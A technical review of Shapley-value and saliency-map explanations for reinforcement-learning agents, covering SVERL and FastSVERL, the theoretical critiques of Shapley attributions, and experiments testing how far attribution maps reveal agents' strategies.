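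The choice between two phases can be explained by subtracting a feature's score for one phase from its score for the other. Because Shapley values are linear, the result is the feature's score for the difference between the two estimates, which determines the choice. If a long queue scores −10 for both phases, the difference is 0, so the queue does not favor either phase. Schreiber and colleagues also report that their approach improved travel time by about 21%, but this is evidence about the controller rather than the explanations.

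The power-grid example is less directly about the agent's behaviour. According to Beechey and colleagues, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) applied SHAP to a state-value function in *Explainable AI in Deep Reinforcement Learning Models for Power System Emergency Control*. An operator could use such scores to see which measurements indicate trouble ahead, but not to learn why the agent took one emergency action instead of another, because a state-value function gives a single number for the situation and does not compare actions.

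*Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for UAV Autonomous Navigation* (He, Nabil and Song, 2020) explains a drone's commands directly. The drone flies towards a goal using a depth image and six numbers, including the distance and angle to the goal. Its policy outputs a forward speed, a climbing speed and a turning rate. The paper compares each command with the network's output for a reference input representing a stationary drone with a clear view, 70 metres from its goal. It converts each comparison into a short text, such as "slow down, climb and turn right", and identifies the features responsible.

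These scores concern behaviour, and He and colleagues present them as the reasons for the network's decisions. The wording of the explanations can mislead the non-expert users they are meant for. "Slow down" means that the drone should fly more slowly than the reference forward speed of 3.71 metres per second, not that it should reduce its current speed. In their example flight, the first explanation includes "slow down", although the drone had presumably hardly begun to move.

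He and colleagues judged the explanations mainly by whether they made sense. At the start, when the drone was not facing its goal, the explanation attributed its turn to the angle to the goal. Later, the heat map highlighted the edge of a stone in the drone's path. They acknowledge that some other explanations did not make sense, and they seem to blame the policy, which they plan to improve. The policy could be at fault, since the drone reached its goal in only about 75% of simulated flights, but so could the explanation method, and they report no test that would distinguish the two. They also call attribution "pretty shallow", because it does not explain how the network combines features.

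A behaviour score cannot show that an action was good. The stated goal of *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Longitudinal Control* (Liessner, Dohmen and Wiering, 2021) is to "justify the agent's behavior" in controlling a car's speed. Beechey and colleagues list that paper among those that applied SHAP to the policy. But behaviour scores can be equally accurate for a car that brakes in time and for one that brakes too late. To justify the braking, we would also need to know how it affects the return.

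### How far the examples support SVERL

The distinction between the three targets seems sound. The first junction alone shows that a feature can matter for an action and not for the return. It is much less clear how useful SVERL's scores would be for a real agent.

The examples in the 2023 and 2025 papers are all small games and grid worlds. Minesweeper has only 16 features, but these form 65,536 coalitions, which Beechey and colleagues describe as close to the limit of exact calculation. Beechey and Şimşek have since developed faster approximations. The 2025 paper gives no worked example with continuous actions, which the drone and many robots use.

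The main check on the scores is whether they agree with intuition, and the 2023 paper concludes that they match and supplement it. As with saliency maps, such agreement is evidence that the scores are plausible, but an error in the same paper shows how weak this evidence can be.

Beechey and colleagues used the example of a taxi that has to collect a passenger and take them to a destination. They reported that the taxi's y coordinate contributed more to the return than its x coordinate. They reasoned that a taxi knowing x but not y might try to pick up the passenger in the wrong place and lose 10 points. In 2025 they reported that they had accidentally swapped the two scores, and that x contributes more in the state where the taxi is on its way to the passenger. They had found a sensible, intuitive reason for the wrong result without noticing the mistake. They maintain that the original discussion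 was not entirely wrong, but it covered only some of the coalitions.

Intuition also gives no guidance in the cases where the scores would be most useful. For two squares in one of the grids, Beechey and colleagues write that they have no natural intuition about which coordinate matters and must rely on the Shapley values. A stronger test would be to remove an input from the running agent and compare the resulting loss of return with the loss SVERL calculates. The case of the road-sign car suggests the two could differ considerably.

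Hiding a feature in only one state can also understate its importance when an agent acts quickly. The drone's policy issues ten commands a second, so hiding the depth image in one state removes it for only a tenth of a second. This would rarely change the outcome, so the image could have an outcome score near zero in almost every state, even if the drone would crash without it. The global version avoids this by hiding the feature throughout.

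Neither version explains a habit. Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026), in *BXRL*, give the example of a music service that plays the same song in response to 10% of requests. Each choice may be fine on its own, so explaining one action would miss the problem, while explaining the whole policy would include much that is irrelevant. They propose expressing the habit as a number calculated from the policy's action probabilities, and adapting SVERL to explain that number instead of the return. For a car that brakes too hard near cyclists, the number could be its average braking force over a fixed set of situations involving cyclists. They have not implemented such an explanation method, so the proposal remains untested.

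## When do Shapley values mislead about a policy?

Shapley values can mislead even when they are exact and the paper states what they explain. For a policy with 16 features, the calculation reduces 65,536 numbers, one for each coalition of features, to 16 scores. Very different policies can produce the same scores, so a reader who sees only the scores cannot tell which policy the agent follows.

### Averaging hides how features combine

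Suppose an agent observes two independent bits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, and acts exactly when they differ. In state (1,0) it acts. Knowing only one bit leaves the probability of acting at 0.5, because the other bit is equally likely to match or differ. Knowing both raises it to 1. Whichever bit is revealed second therefore adds 0.5, and averaging over the two orders gives each bit a Shapley value of 0.25.

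The two sensors that always agree also scored 0.25 each under the conditional choice, but for the opposite reason, since the credit went to whichever sensor came first. A policy that adds its inputs can get the same scores. An example is a policy that acts with probability 0, 0.5 or 1 when none, one or both of two independent bits are 1, explained at state (1,1).

| Known | Bits must differ | Bits add up | Sensors always agree (conditional) |
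|---|---|---|---|
| Neither input | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| One input | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Both inputs | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Score of each input | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Anyone deciding whether to monitor one input or two needs to know which column applies. One sensor is enough to predict the action with certainty, but when the action depends on two bits differing, one bit is useless without the other.

An interaction index recovers some of this information. For two features, it compares what they add together with what they add separately:

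interaction = g(both) − g(first only) − g(second only) + g(neither)

The result is 0.5 for the bits that must differ, 0 for the bits that add up and −0.5 for the sensors. A positive number means that the features add more together than separately, and a negative number means that they overlap. With more than two features, the Shapley interaction index averages this quantity over the coalitions C of the remaining features:

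Iᵢⱼ = Σ [|C|! (n − |C| − 2)! / (n − 1)!] × [g(C ∪ {i, j}) − g(C ∪ {i}) − g(C ∪ {j}) + g(C)]

A pairwise interaction index only partly solves this problem, because it is also an average. Suppose an agent acts exactly when an odd number of three independent bits are 1. In a state where it acts, every pair of bits has an interaction of 0.25, although knowing two bits without the third doesn't help predict whether the agent acts. An index for groups of three would show that all three bits matter together, but the number of groups grows quickly. An agent with 36 features has 630 pairs and 7,140 groups of three.

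The index also depends on the characteristic function. The two sensors have an interaction of −0.5 under the conditional choice, but 0 under the marginal choice because the policy uses only one of them. The −0.5 therefore reflects overlap in the sensors' information rather than how the network uses them. If a policy acts when either of two independent bits is 1, the interaction in state (1,1) is −0.25 under both choices. Here the overlap is in the policy, since either bit alone is enough for it to act.

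### Multiplied and duplicated features

*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) gives a more general version of the differing-bits problem. Its example is a model that multiplies together independent features, each with an average of zero. If even one feature is unknown, the expected product is zero, so every feature gets an equal share of the output, whatever its value.

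Suppose a policy's output is the product of two features with values of 10 and 0.1. The output is 1, and each feature gets a Shapley value of 0.5, even though raising the smaller feature by one unit would increase the output by 10 and raising the larger by one unit would increase it by only 0.1.

Kumar and colleagues conclude that Shapley values suit models that add up separate effects and are much less informative about others. The equal split is defensible as a division of credit, since the product needs both features, but it misleads people who read the scores as a guide to what would happen if a feature changed. The result applies directly to a policy with a continuous output of this form. An agent's features will rarely be independent and centred on zero, so we should not expect exactly equal scores, but averaging can hide the same kind of dependence even when those conditions don't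 hold.

A second problem arises when two features carry the same information. Kumar and colleagues show that under the conditional choice, adding a copy of one feature changes the scores of all the features, even if the model's output stays the same. In the braking car example, the pedestrian's distance scored 0.5 and the car's own speed scored 0.3. Those scores would change if the observation listed the speed twice, in metres per second and in kilometres per hour.

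| Feature | Speed listed once | Speed listed twice |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian's distance | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| Speed (m/s) | 0.30 | 0.13 |
| Speed (km/h) | – | 0.13 |

The speed used to score 60% as much as the distance, and now each of the two speed readings scores 25% as much. Together they score less than the single reading did, even though the car drives exactly as before. Overlapping features are common in agents. The lever robot, for example, observes both its joint angles and distances that depend on them. One proposed remedy counts only the feature orders in which causes come before their effects, so a reading calculated from another reading scores zero. Kumar and colleagues object that the scores then depend on how much the analyst knows about the causes.

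Correlated features also make scores unstable from one training run to the next. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) argues that no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete at once when features are strongly correlated. In its example, a model is retrained 20 times with different random seeds, and SHAP ranks income first about half the time and the debt-to-income ratio first the other half. According to the paper, SHAP describes each model correctly. A ranking from one training run may therefore be right about that agent's policy but not hold for other agents trained the same way.

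### Features that are logically irrelevant

*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) compares Shapley values with a logical definition of relevance. The definition uses sets of features whose values guarantee the output, whatever values the other features take. Such a set is minimal if removing any feature from it would lose the guarantee. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal set and irrelevant otherwise.

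One of their examples has three bits, which we can treat as a car's gear setting, front sensor and rear sensor. The car brakes exactly when the front sensor detects an obstacle in forward gear, or the rear sensor detects one in reverse. Suppose the car is in forward gear with a clear road ahead and an obstacle behind it, so it does not brake. The gear and the front sensor are enough to determine this, so the rear sensor is irrelevant.

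If all eight combinations of readings are equally likely, the scores for braking are −0.25 for the gear, −0.375 for the front sensor and 0.125 for the rear sensor. The rear sensor gets a score because it is revealed before the gear in some orders. While the gear is unknown, the car might be in reverse, so an obstacle behind it makes braking more likely.

The irrelevant feature at least has the smallest score here. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, give a numerical example in which the ranking is wrong too. If we rescale its outputs to probabilities, it describes a policy with two sensors:

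| Sensor 1 | Sensor 2 | Probability of braking |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 or 1 | 0.75 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |

When both sensors read 1, sensor 1's reading alone fixes the probability at 0.75, so changing sensor 2 would make no difference. Yet if all four states are equally likely, sensor 1 has a Shapley value of 0 and sensor 2 has a value of 0.125. Learning sensor 1's reading first raises the probability from 0.625 to 0.75, but learning it after sensor 2's lowers the probability from 0.875 to 0.75, and the two changes cancel.

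*A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that irrelevant features can outrank relevant ones in yes-or-no functions with any number of variables. *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024) constructs functions in which a relevant feature scores exactly zero. These proofs establish only that such functions exist, not how often trained networks behave this way, which *A Refutation* leaves to future research.

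Huang and Marques-Silva assume that every feature is binary and that all inputs are equally likely. A policy that chooses between two actions using binary features fits the first assumption, so the examples apply to it unchanged. The second rarely holds, because an agent visits some states far more often than others. Unequal visit frequencies can remove an exact cancellation without removing the problem. If sensor 2 had the value 1 in 60% of states instead of 50%, and the sensors stayed independent, sensor 1 would score −0.025 and sensor 2 would score 0.1.

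The critics have changed their minds about the cause. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) called the use of Shapley values for explanation fundamentally flawed and suggested that some coalitions should not count. *The Explanation Game* (2025) says that the flaws "result solely from the choice of characteristic function". Létoffé and colleagues agree and favour a characteristic function based on the logical definition. The simplest such function gives a coalition a value of 1 if it guarantees the output and 0 if it does not. The gear and the front sensor then score 0.5 each and the rear sensor scores 0. In the two-sensor policy, sensor 1 gets all the credit.

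This repair seems to suit claims such as "these two readings were enough to stop the car from braking". *Shapley Revisited* (2025) likewise treats zero as the natural score for a feature outside every minimal set. The usual scores instead measure how much a reading changes our expectations while other readings are still unknown. Neither kind of score is wrong in itself, but it is misleading to present one as the other.

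The repair would also be hard to apply to a neural policy. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) argues that the new characteristic functions are at least as hard to compute as the old one. A guarantee has to cover every possible input, including states that never occur. If the probability of braking shifts slightly with every feature, guaranteeing its exact value may require fixing all of them. Létoffé and colleagues allow a tolerance for numerical outputs, but the scores could depend on the tolerance chosen.

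### What a score says about nearby states

A positive attribution is poor evidence of what would happen if a feature changed slightly, though people often use attributions to predict this. Kumar and colleagues describe a model whose only feature has an attribution of 2 at the point where the output reaches its maximum, so any change to the feature would lower the output.

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove a general result about such predictions. It covers attribution methods with two properties:

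- **Completeness:** The scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over a reference distribution. This is the efficiency axiom with a particular reference level.
- **Linearity:** If a model adds up separate functions of each feature, a feature's score depends only on its own function.

Suppose a user has two hypotheses about how the output responds to one feature near the current input, for example that it rises or falls with the feature, and must use the scores to choose between them. The theorem shows that no rule for choosing can do better than random guessing in the worst case. That is, the rule's specificity can be no higher than one minus its sensitivity, which is what a coin flip achieves.

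The theorem assumes that the feature varies continuously around its current value and that the reference distribution includes some values outside the range the user is asking about. It also assumes that the class of possible models is flexible enough to behave in either of the hypothesised ways inside that range and to follow various piecewise linear functions outside it, as neural networks generally are.

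A policy with one feature shows why a Shapley value may not reveal how an agent would respond if that feature changed. Suppose a car observes only its distance from a pedestrian, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 metres. It brakes with probability 0.8 at 20 metres and 0.5 on average, so the Shapley value of distance at 20 metres is 0.3. Between 10 and 30 metres, the probability might stay at 0.8, fall steadily from 1 to 0.6, or rise steadily from 0.6 to 1. All three average 0.8 over that range, so if the probability averages 0.425 at other distances, the Shapley value is 0.3 in each case. We therefore cannot tell from the score whether the car would be more or less likely to brake at 22 metres.

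The theorem applies most directly to marginal Shapley values for unbounded outputs, such as a neural network's estimate of the return. An action probability has to stay between 0 and 1, which limits how far the policy's behaviour elsewhere can move the score. Conditional Shapley values are not linear in the theorem's sense when features are related, because they gave credit to a sensor that the policy did not use. SVERL's outcome scores are not complete in the theorem's sense, because they use a different reference level. The example of the pedestrian's distance does not need the theorem, because with one feature, efficiency alone fixes the score, and the marginal and conditional choices agree.

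Trained networks may be better behaved than the worst case, so Bilodeau and colleagues also consider very simple models of the form axⁿ − x, with a drawn at random from a normal distribution. At x = 1, under a mild condition on the reference distribution, the sign of the Shapley value disagrees with the sign of the slope in between 25% and 50% of cases.

They also trained ten networks on each of eight tabular and image datasets. They varied one feature at a time in 20 test examples and checked whether the scores predicted the change in the output. SHAP and integrated gradients, another complete and linear method, did little better than chance. Simpler methods such as gradients could do better on tabular data, but no method clearly beat chance on images. None of the networks was a reinforcement-learning policy, so we don't know how often the scores would fail for agents.

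Bilodeau and colleagues recommend testing the model directly. To find out whether the car would brake more readily at 22 metres, we can give the network that distance and read off the probability. This takes one evaluation, whereas exact Shapley values for 16 features need tens of thousands of coalition values. However, the result applies only to the change we test, and changing one feature may create a state that could not occur.

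### States the agent has not visited

SVERL's conditional scores average over the states the agent visits, and marginal scores usually draw their replacement values from the same states. We therefore cannot learn much from either about situations the agent has not encountered.

Shapley values can't reveal how a policy depends on a feature that never varies in the data. Suppose a car has driven only in constant daylight, so its brightness sensor always gives the same reading. Under the conditional choice, learning the brightness rules out no states, so the expected output stays the same. Under the marginal choice, the replacement reading is the same as the original. Brightness scores zero either way, even if the network would stop braking after dark. A reader could easily take the zero to mean that the car can be trusted at night.

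The reference level also depends on which states the agent visits. If the car brakes with probability 0.9 in some state and its average is 0.6, as in city traffic, its scores in that state add up to 0.3. With an average of 0.1, as on a motorway, they add up to 0.8. A reader comparing the two sets of scores might conclude that the features matter more on the motorway, even though only the reference level has changed.

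Papers therefore need to say which states they averaged over. Beechey and colleagues criticise the earlier traffic-signal work by Rizzo and colleagues for not specifying this, and think the omission will probably lead to misreadings. They also warn that Shapley values do not reveal causal mechanisms or an agent's internal reasoning.

Recalculating the scores with states from a new environment helps only once the agent has run in it. An engineer who wants to know in advance how the car will behave at night has to test it on night-time inputs, preferably in a simulator where the car's actions affect its next inputs.

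### Estimating the scores

Most agents have too many features for exact calculation of Shapley values. The number of coalitions doubles with each extra feature and reaches about 69 billion for 36 features. Each coalition's value is also an average over states. Researchers therefore estimate the scores, using three main approaches.

The simplest sampling method for estimating Shapley values picks a random order of the features, adds them one at a time, and records how much each one changes the output. The average over many orders approaches the exact score, but halving the typical error takes about four times as many orders. Beechey and colleagues outline a version for agents, which also samples states that match the known features. The calculation has to start again for each new state and whenever the policy changes.

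**KernelSHAP.** This method, from the SHAP package, uses the fact that Shapley values are also the solution to a regression problem. It predicts the value of a coalition by adding its members' scores to g(∅), and it looks for the scores that make these predictions as accurate as possible. The scores must also satisfy efficiency. Each coalition's squared error gets the weight:

w(C) = (n − 1) / [(number of coalitions of size |C|) × |C| × (n − |C|)]

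With 16 features, KernelSHAP gives a coalition of one feature 3,432 times the weight of a coalition of eight. It would recover the exact Shapley values for its characteristic function if it used every coalition, but in practice it uses a sample.

SHAP's errors can be large enough to change how it ranks features. Huang and Marques-Silva compared SHAP's output with exact Shapley values for classifiers that allow exact calculation. The values essentially never matched, and the order of the features almost never did. They calculated the exact values assuming that all inputs are equally likely, so some of the disagreement may come from different assumptions about the inputs rather than from sampling.

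A network can learn to estimate Shapley values directly. Training it takes a lot of computation, but it can then produce estimates for any state almost immediately. FastSHAP did this for classifiers, and Beechey and Şimşek adapted it to agents as FastSVERL.

### How FastSVERL works

To explain a policy's behaviour, FastSVERL trains two networks:

1. It runs the policy and stores the states that the agent visits.
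2. It trains a characteristic model to estimate g(C). It hides a random set of features in each state by replacing them with a value that never occurs, and the model predicts the policy's action probabilities from the rest. Several states can look identical once features are hidden. The model makes the smallest squared error by predicting their average, which is the conditional definition of g(C).
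3. It trains a Shapley model, which takes a complete state and an action and outputs a score for each feature. For each sampled coalition, the scores of its members should add up to g(C) − g(∅). Coalitions come up in proportion to the KernelSHAP weights.
4. It adds the same amount to every score so that the total satisfies efficiency.

A correct total is no evidence that the individual scores are right. In the braking example, the scores should add up to 0.8. If the Shapley model outputs 0.45 for the distance and 0.25 for the speed, the last step adds 0.05 to each and recovers the correct scores of 0.5 and 0.3. But if it outputs 0.3 and 0.4, the same step produces 0.35 and 0.45, which also add up to 0.8 but rank the features in the wrong order.

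Explaining the predicted return works in the same way, with the estimated return as the target. Explaining the actual return needs another network, because hiding features in one state can affect rewards many steps later. This network takes the state to be explained and the coalition as extra inputs, so it doesn't need a separate training run for each combination of state and coalition. It can learn from new or stored episodes.

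Beechey and Şimşek prove that their behaviour and prediction scores are exact for visited states if the networks are flexible enough and training finds the best possible solution. In practice, training is not guaranteed to find that solution. They give no similar proof for the network that estimates the actual return.

### How accurate the estimates are

Beechey and Şimşek tested FastSVERL mainly on versions of Mastermind. They could compare its estimates with exact scores only in the smaller ones.

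| Mastermind version | Features | States | Exact scores available for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-letter code, 2 guesses | 8 | 53 | Behaviour, outcomes and predictions |
| 3-letter code, 3 guesses | 15 | Over 100,000 | Behaviour and predictions |
| 4-letter code, 6 guesses | 36 | At least 280 billion | None |

In the smallest game, the mean squared errors for the behaviour characteristic, the outcome characteristic and the outcome scores were all below 0.01. A mean squared error of 0.01 corresponds to a typical mistake of 0.1, which would be serious for a behaviour score of 0.25 but less so for a return that varies by several points. Errors also accumulated, since a Shapley model trained on an estimated characteristic function was less accurate than one trained on the exact one.

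In a separate test on grids with different numbers of dimensions, the amount of training grew with the number of states but hardly at all with the number of features. This is encouraging, but the grids compared had the same number of states, and adding a feature usually creates more states. In a grid with ten positions along each side, for example, each extra dimension multiplies the number of states by ten.

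Training also converged reliably in the largest games. The behaviour model for 36 features needed about 1.2 million updates for the characteristic function and 0.7 million for the scores, about the same as with 24 features. Beechey and Şimşek note that convergence does not measure accuracy. The Shapley model can fit the characteristic model very well while both are wrong.

Beechey and Şimşek check their estimates for the largest game by judging whether one example makes sense. After four guesses, the agent has enough information to work out that the code contains one B and three Cs. Most of the estimated credit goes to guesses two to four, and roughly none goes to the first guess or the unused rows. They take the near-zero scores for the unused rows as a sign that the policy does not need them and that the estimates satisfy nullity.

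The sixth row's score is weak evidence about the policy. The row is empty whenever the agent still has a guess to make, so its exact score is zero for any policy. An estimate near zero is therefore a useful check on the method. The first guess's score is harder to interpret. Beechey and Şimşek describe the guess as redundant by this stage, but redundant features usually share credit under the conditional choice, as the two sensors did. A neutral score might be correct or an estimation error, and nobody can check because the exact score is infeasible to compute.

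Beechey and Şimşek also tried leaving out the characteristic model. In place of g(C), they trained the Shapley model on the policy's output in one randomly chosen state that matches the known features. Each output is a noisy estimate, but the noise averages out over training. In the smallest game, this halved the total training time and did as well as using exact values. It saved little time for outcome scores, where most of the computation goes into estimating returns. It also requires stored states that match the known features, and these will be scarce if the features are continuous sensor readings.

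### Old data and changing agents

Sometimes collecting new data is unsafe or too expensive, and only the states from the agent's training are available. Earlier versions of the policy, which may have behaved quite differently from the current one, visited those states. To try to correct for this, FastSVERL weights each stored state by the current policy's probability of taking the recorded action, divided by the earlier policy's probability of taking it.

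In the smallest Mastermind game, weighting the old data reduced the error, but new data from the current policy reduced it further. In a small grid world, weighting made the estimates worse until Beechey and Şimşek rescaled the weights within each batch of training examples. Weighting cannot help with states missing from the old data.

It is not clear why the weights helped. If the earlier policy braked in some state with probability 0.3 and the current one brakes with probability 0.9, the weight is 3 when the stored action was braking and 1/7 when it was coasting. The average weight for that state is 0.3 × 3 + 0.7 × 1/7 = 1, so on average the state counts as much as it would without the weights. The average is also 1 in any other state where the earlier policy had some chance of taking each action the current one might take. The weights would correct for differences in the actions chosen,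 but FastSVERL's training error depends only on the state, so the correction should be for how often each policy reaches that state.

An accurate explanation can also go out of date quickly if the agent is still learning. Beechey and Şimşek trained the explanation networks alongside an agent and varied how often they updated them. With one or two updates per agent update, errors in the prediction scores rose sharply just as the agent's performance improved fastest, but with 10 or 50 they stayed relatively low throughout. An engineer monitoring training would therefore get the least reliable explanations when the agent's behaviour is changing most, unless the explanation networks are updated many times more often than the agent.

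## Can people infer an agent's strategy from attributions?

People can sometimes use an attribution map to discover that an agent relies on a particular input, but they are much worse at using it to work out the agent's strategy or goal. The map only assigns a brightness to each part of the screen, so the viewer has to guess which object the bright pixels represent, what the agent has learned about it, and how this leads to the action.

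### Claims that nobody tested

Atrey and colleagues collected their 46 claims by searching 90 papers that cited the original descriptions of four kinds of map. Gradient maps show how strongly the output responds to a small change in each pixel. Perturbation maps show how far the output moves when one area of the screen is blurred, and object maps show how far it moves when one object is covered. Attention maps plot the network's attention weights.

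| | Attention maps | Gradient maps | Object maps | Perturbation maps | All maps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims in the survey | 9 | 21 | 5 | 11 | 46 |
| Claims that explain the behaviour | 8 | 19 | 4 | 9 | 40 |
| Claims with a further experiment | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 |

Some of the claims are hard to test. One paper reported that an agent in the racing game Enduro "celebrates in advance", based on the bright area moving from the other cars to the display that counts down to the target. Another paper stated that an agent in Seaquest had misunderstood a diver as an enemy. Atrey and colleagues object that it is unclear what experiment could refute a claim about misunderstanding.

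Other claims would be easy to test. Mott and colleagues described "trip-wires" of attention on both sides of the player's ship in Space Invaders, and wrote that the agent dodges as soon as a bullet crosses one. An experimenter could place bullets just inside and just outside the supposed wires, but the survey lists no such test. The zero for attention maps may be slightly too low, though, because Mott and colleagues pasted a fish into Seaquest, which bears on their claim that the agent attends to enemies.

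For three of the claims, experiments added evidence from the agents' behaviour. In one case, maps suggested that a Ms. Pac-Man agent had memorised positions, so the researchers added a pellet beside a path it had followed in training. The agent ignored the pellet and repeated its old moves. The same researchers inverted the triangle of ships in Space Invaders, and the agent kept shooting from the left. In the third case, images of a Seaquest agent's preferred states suggested that it had not learned to surface when its oxygen was low. The researchers then watched it play and found that it mostly died of suffocation.

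This kind of follow-up still seems unusual. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that researchers typically draw maps for one agent in a few states and interpret them by eye. It found only two earlier studies that analysed such maps systematically and quantitatively.

### Moving a tunnel, a score and some enemies

Atrey and colleagues propose a standard form for claims based on saliency maps, in which each claim should name the bright objects, what the agent has learned about them, and the resulting behaviour. They watched agents play two Atari games, picked three interpretations that seemed natural, and rewrote them in this form. They then tested these claims with Toybox, a version of the games that lets an experimenter edit the state of play, and drew gradient, perturbation and object maps for each altered game.

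The first test used Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to destroy a wall of bricks. Strong agents often open a tunnel through the wall, and the ball then scores quickly by bouncing around above the bricks. The map was bright around the tunnel, which suggested that the agent had learned to recognise a partly finished tunnel and aim at it. If so, moving the tunnel should move the bright area with it.

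The brightness did not reliably follow the tunnel. The tunnel became less bright when the researchers shifted the bricks to the left and brighter when they shifted them to the right. Because the paddle was on the right, they also tried moving the ball and paddle to the far left along with the bricks, but this did not restore the original pattern. They concluded that the brightness depended heavily on the tunnel's location and that the agent does not aim at tunnels in general.

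The experiment supports a slightly weaker claim. The researchers measured how bright the tunnel was on the map, not where the agent sent the ball, so the agent may have aimed at the moved tunnel without the map showing it. Even then, the map would be a poor guide to whether the agent was aiming.

The other two tests used Amidar, a game in which the player has to cover a network of passages while avoiding enemies. The score display was often as bright as the player's character. This suggested that the agent used the score to guide its route, perhaps by memorising which move goes with which score. The researchers changed the displayed score in four ways and recorded 50 runs of up to 1,000 steps for each.

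The agent's reward differed under each change, usually because it died early, but the brightness of the score hardly differed from its level in normal play. The table gives the correlation between the change in reward and the change in brightness.

| Displayed score | Object maps | Perturbation maps | Gradient maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reset to 0 every 5–20 steps | 0.27 | −0.10 | not reported |
| Set to a random number every 5–20 steps | 0.14 | −0.02 | 0.28 |
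| Fixed for the whole game | 0.04 | −0.02 | 0.29 |
| Starts at 3,000 and falls | 0.12 | −0.09 | 0.26 |

The paper's text describes all but one of the object-map correlations as statistically insignificant, but in its table only the correlation of 0.04 is insignificant. The correlations are still too weak to support the maps, because even one of 0.29 accounts for only about 8% of the variation. Some of the correlation may come from the method, which set the brightness to zero once the agent had died.

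The map arguably showed correctly that the score mattered to the agent, since tampering with the score harmed it, but the map could not show what the agent used the score for. A score that starts at 3,000 and falls never occurs in normal play, so some of the harm may have come from the unfamiliar numbers rather than from losing the score as a guide.

The researchers based the last test on their observation that enemies seemed brighter when they were close to the player. This suggested that the agent had learned to spot and avoid nearby enemies. They measured the distance and brightness of all five enemies over 1,000 frames, then moved enemies closer or further away.

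In the object maps, closer enemies were brighter in some cases and dimmer in others, even in normal play, and moving the enemies had almost no effect on their brightness. The paper's text reports no correlation for the perturbation maps, but in normal play all five enemies were somewhat brighter in them when they were close, with correlations between brightness and distance of −0.19 to −0.32. When the researchers moved the enemies, the effect was inconsistent in direction and statistically significant for only one of them. The viewers' impression therefore had some basis in the perturbation maps, but distance mostly did not cause the brightness.

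Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are an exploratory tool rather than an explanatory one. People can use a map to form a hypothesis, but they need other evidence to support it. The study tested only two games, apparently with one trained agent for each, so its results do not show how often interpretations of this kind are wrong.

### Does this apply to attention weights and Shapley values?

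The interventions tested only gradient, perturbation and object maps, so the numbers above do not apply to attention weights or Shapley values. An attention map might have kept highlighting the tunnel as it moved across the screen.

The gap in the reasoning carries over from one method to another because it does not depend on how a method calculates its attributions. Even if every method marked the score display as important to the Amidar agent, the agent might be using the display as a clock, matching it to a memorised route, or simply reacting badly to unusual digits. One number per input cannot distinguish between these explanations. For example, the attention-based agent that Tang and colleagues trained with a noisy background selected patches of noise and apparently used them to work out where not to drive.

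Shapley values remove some of the guesswork when the features have names. A score for "distance to the nearest enemy" is less ambiguous than a bright patch in an attention map, which might stand for the enemy, the corridor or the pellets under it. The efficiency axiom also means that if a change to the game makes an action more likely and the reference level stays the same, at least one score has to change, though it may not be the score of the altered feature.

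In Amidar, conditional Shapley values could create another problem by crediting the score display even if the network ignored it. The game is deterministic, so an agent that follows much the same route each time will reach a given score at about the same point, which would make the display a good predictor of the agent's next move.

### The planted hint

The best evidence in favour of maps comes from *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (Greydanus, Koul and colleagues, 2017), which introduced the perturbation maps that Atrey and colleagues tested. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues trained networks to copy a strong expert and added a row of hint pixels to the top of each frame. The brightness of these pixels encoded the expert's most likely action for one group of agents, while a control group saw random pixels.

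Both groups of agents played at or above the human baseline after 3 million frames of training, and the researchers could not tell them apart by watching them play. Their maps differed clearly in all three games. Agents with useful hints depended on the hint pixels, while the control agents depended on the game itself.

Greydanus and colleagues also asked 31 students to compare two of the Breakout agents. The students first watched videos without maps and then the same videos with maps.

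| Which agent has the more robust strategy? | Without maps | With maps |
|---|---|---|
| The control agent (correct) | 35.5% | 58.1% |
| The agent that uses hints | 48.4% | 25.8% |
| Can't tell | 16.1% | 16.1% |

With the maps, 67.7% of the students also identified the hint pixels as the cheating agent's main source of information. The maps helped, but everyone saw them second, so a second viewing may have contributed too. A quarter of the students still preferred the cheating agent.

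The planted hint is an unusually easy case. The researchers knew in advance which pixels were suspect, and they noted that the experiment shows the maps can find regions "we already know to be important". The pixels had no legitimate role in the game, so any reliance on them was a fault. They were also in a fixed place away from the action, and the researchers had a control agent for comparison. A shortcut that arises naturally may involve an object that belongs in the game, such as the opponent's paddle in Pong, and a viewer would have little reason to suspect it.

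The question was also narrow. The viewer had to find out whether the agent used a certain region, which is close to what a perturbation map measures. Greydanus and colleagues' broader claims were much less secure. In Pong, they noticed that their agent seemed to depend on little besides its own paddle as the ball approached, and they inferred that it had learned a precise series of moves that exploits the predictable opponent. This may be right, but they did not test it, for example by making the opponent less predictable.

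They also used maps in the exploratory way that Atrey and colleagues recommend. Their Ms. Pac-Man agents played badly, and the maps suggested that the agents were not tracking the ghosts. This prompted the researchers to check the rewards, and they found that being caught by a ghost carried no penalty, which the maps alone could not have revealed.

### What non-experts learn from maps

Controlled studies have found at most small benefits from showing attribution maps to non-experts. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) tested 124 people who had never taken a course in AI. Participants watched an agent play a simple strategy game in which it chose one of four objects to attack at each of 14 decisions. They predicted each choice before seeing it, and at the end they described how the agent worked.

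One group of participants saw only the game, a second also saw saliency maps, a third also saw reward bars, and a fourth saw the game with both. The agent estimated six kinds of future reward separately, such as points for destroying an enemy fort and penalties for damaging a friendly one, and the bars showed these estimates for each possible action. The researchers told participants that the maps were "like where the eyeballs of the AI fall", which may have encouraged them to read the maps as a record of gaze rather than a measure of influence.

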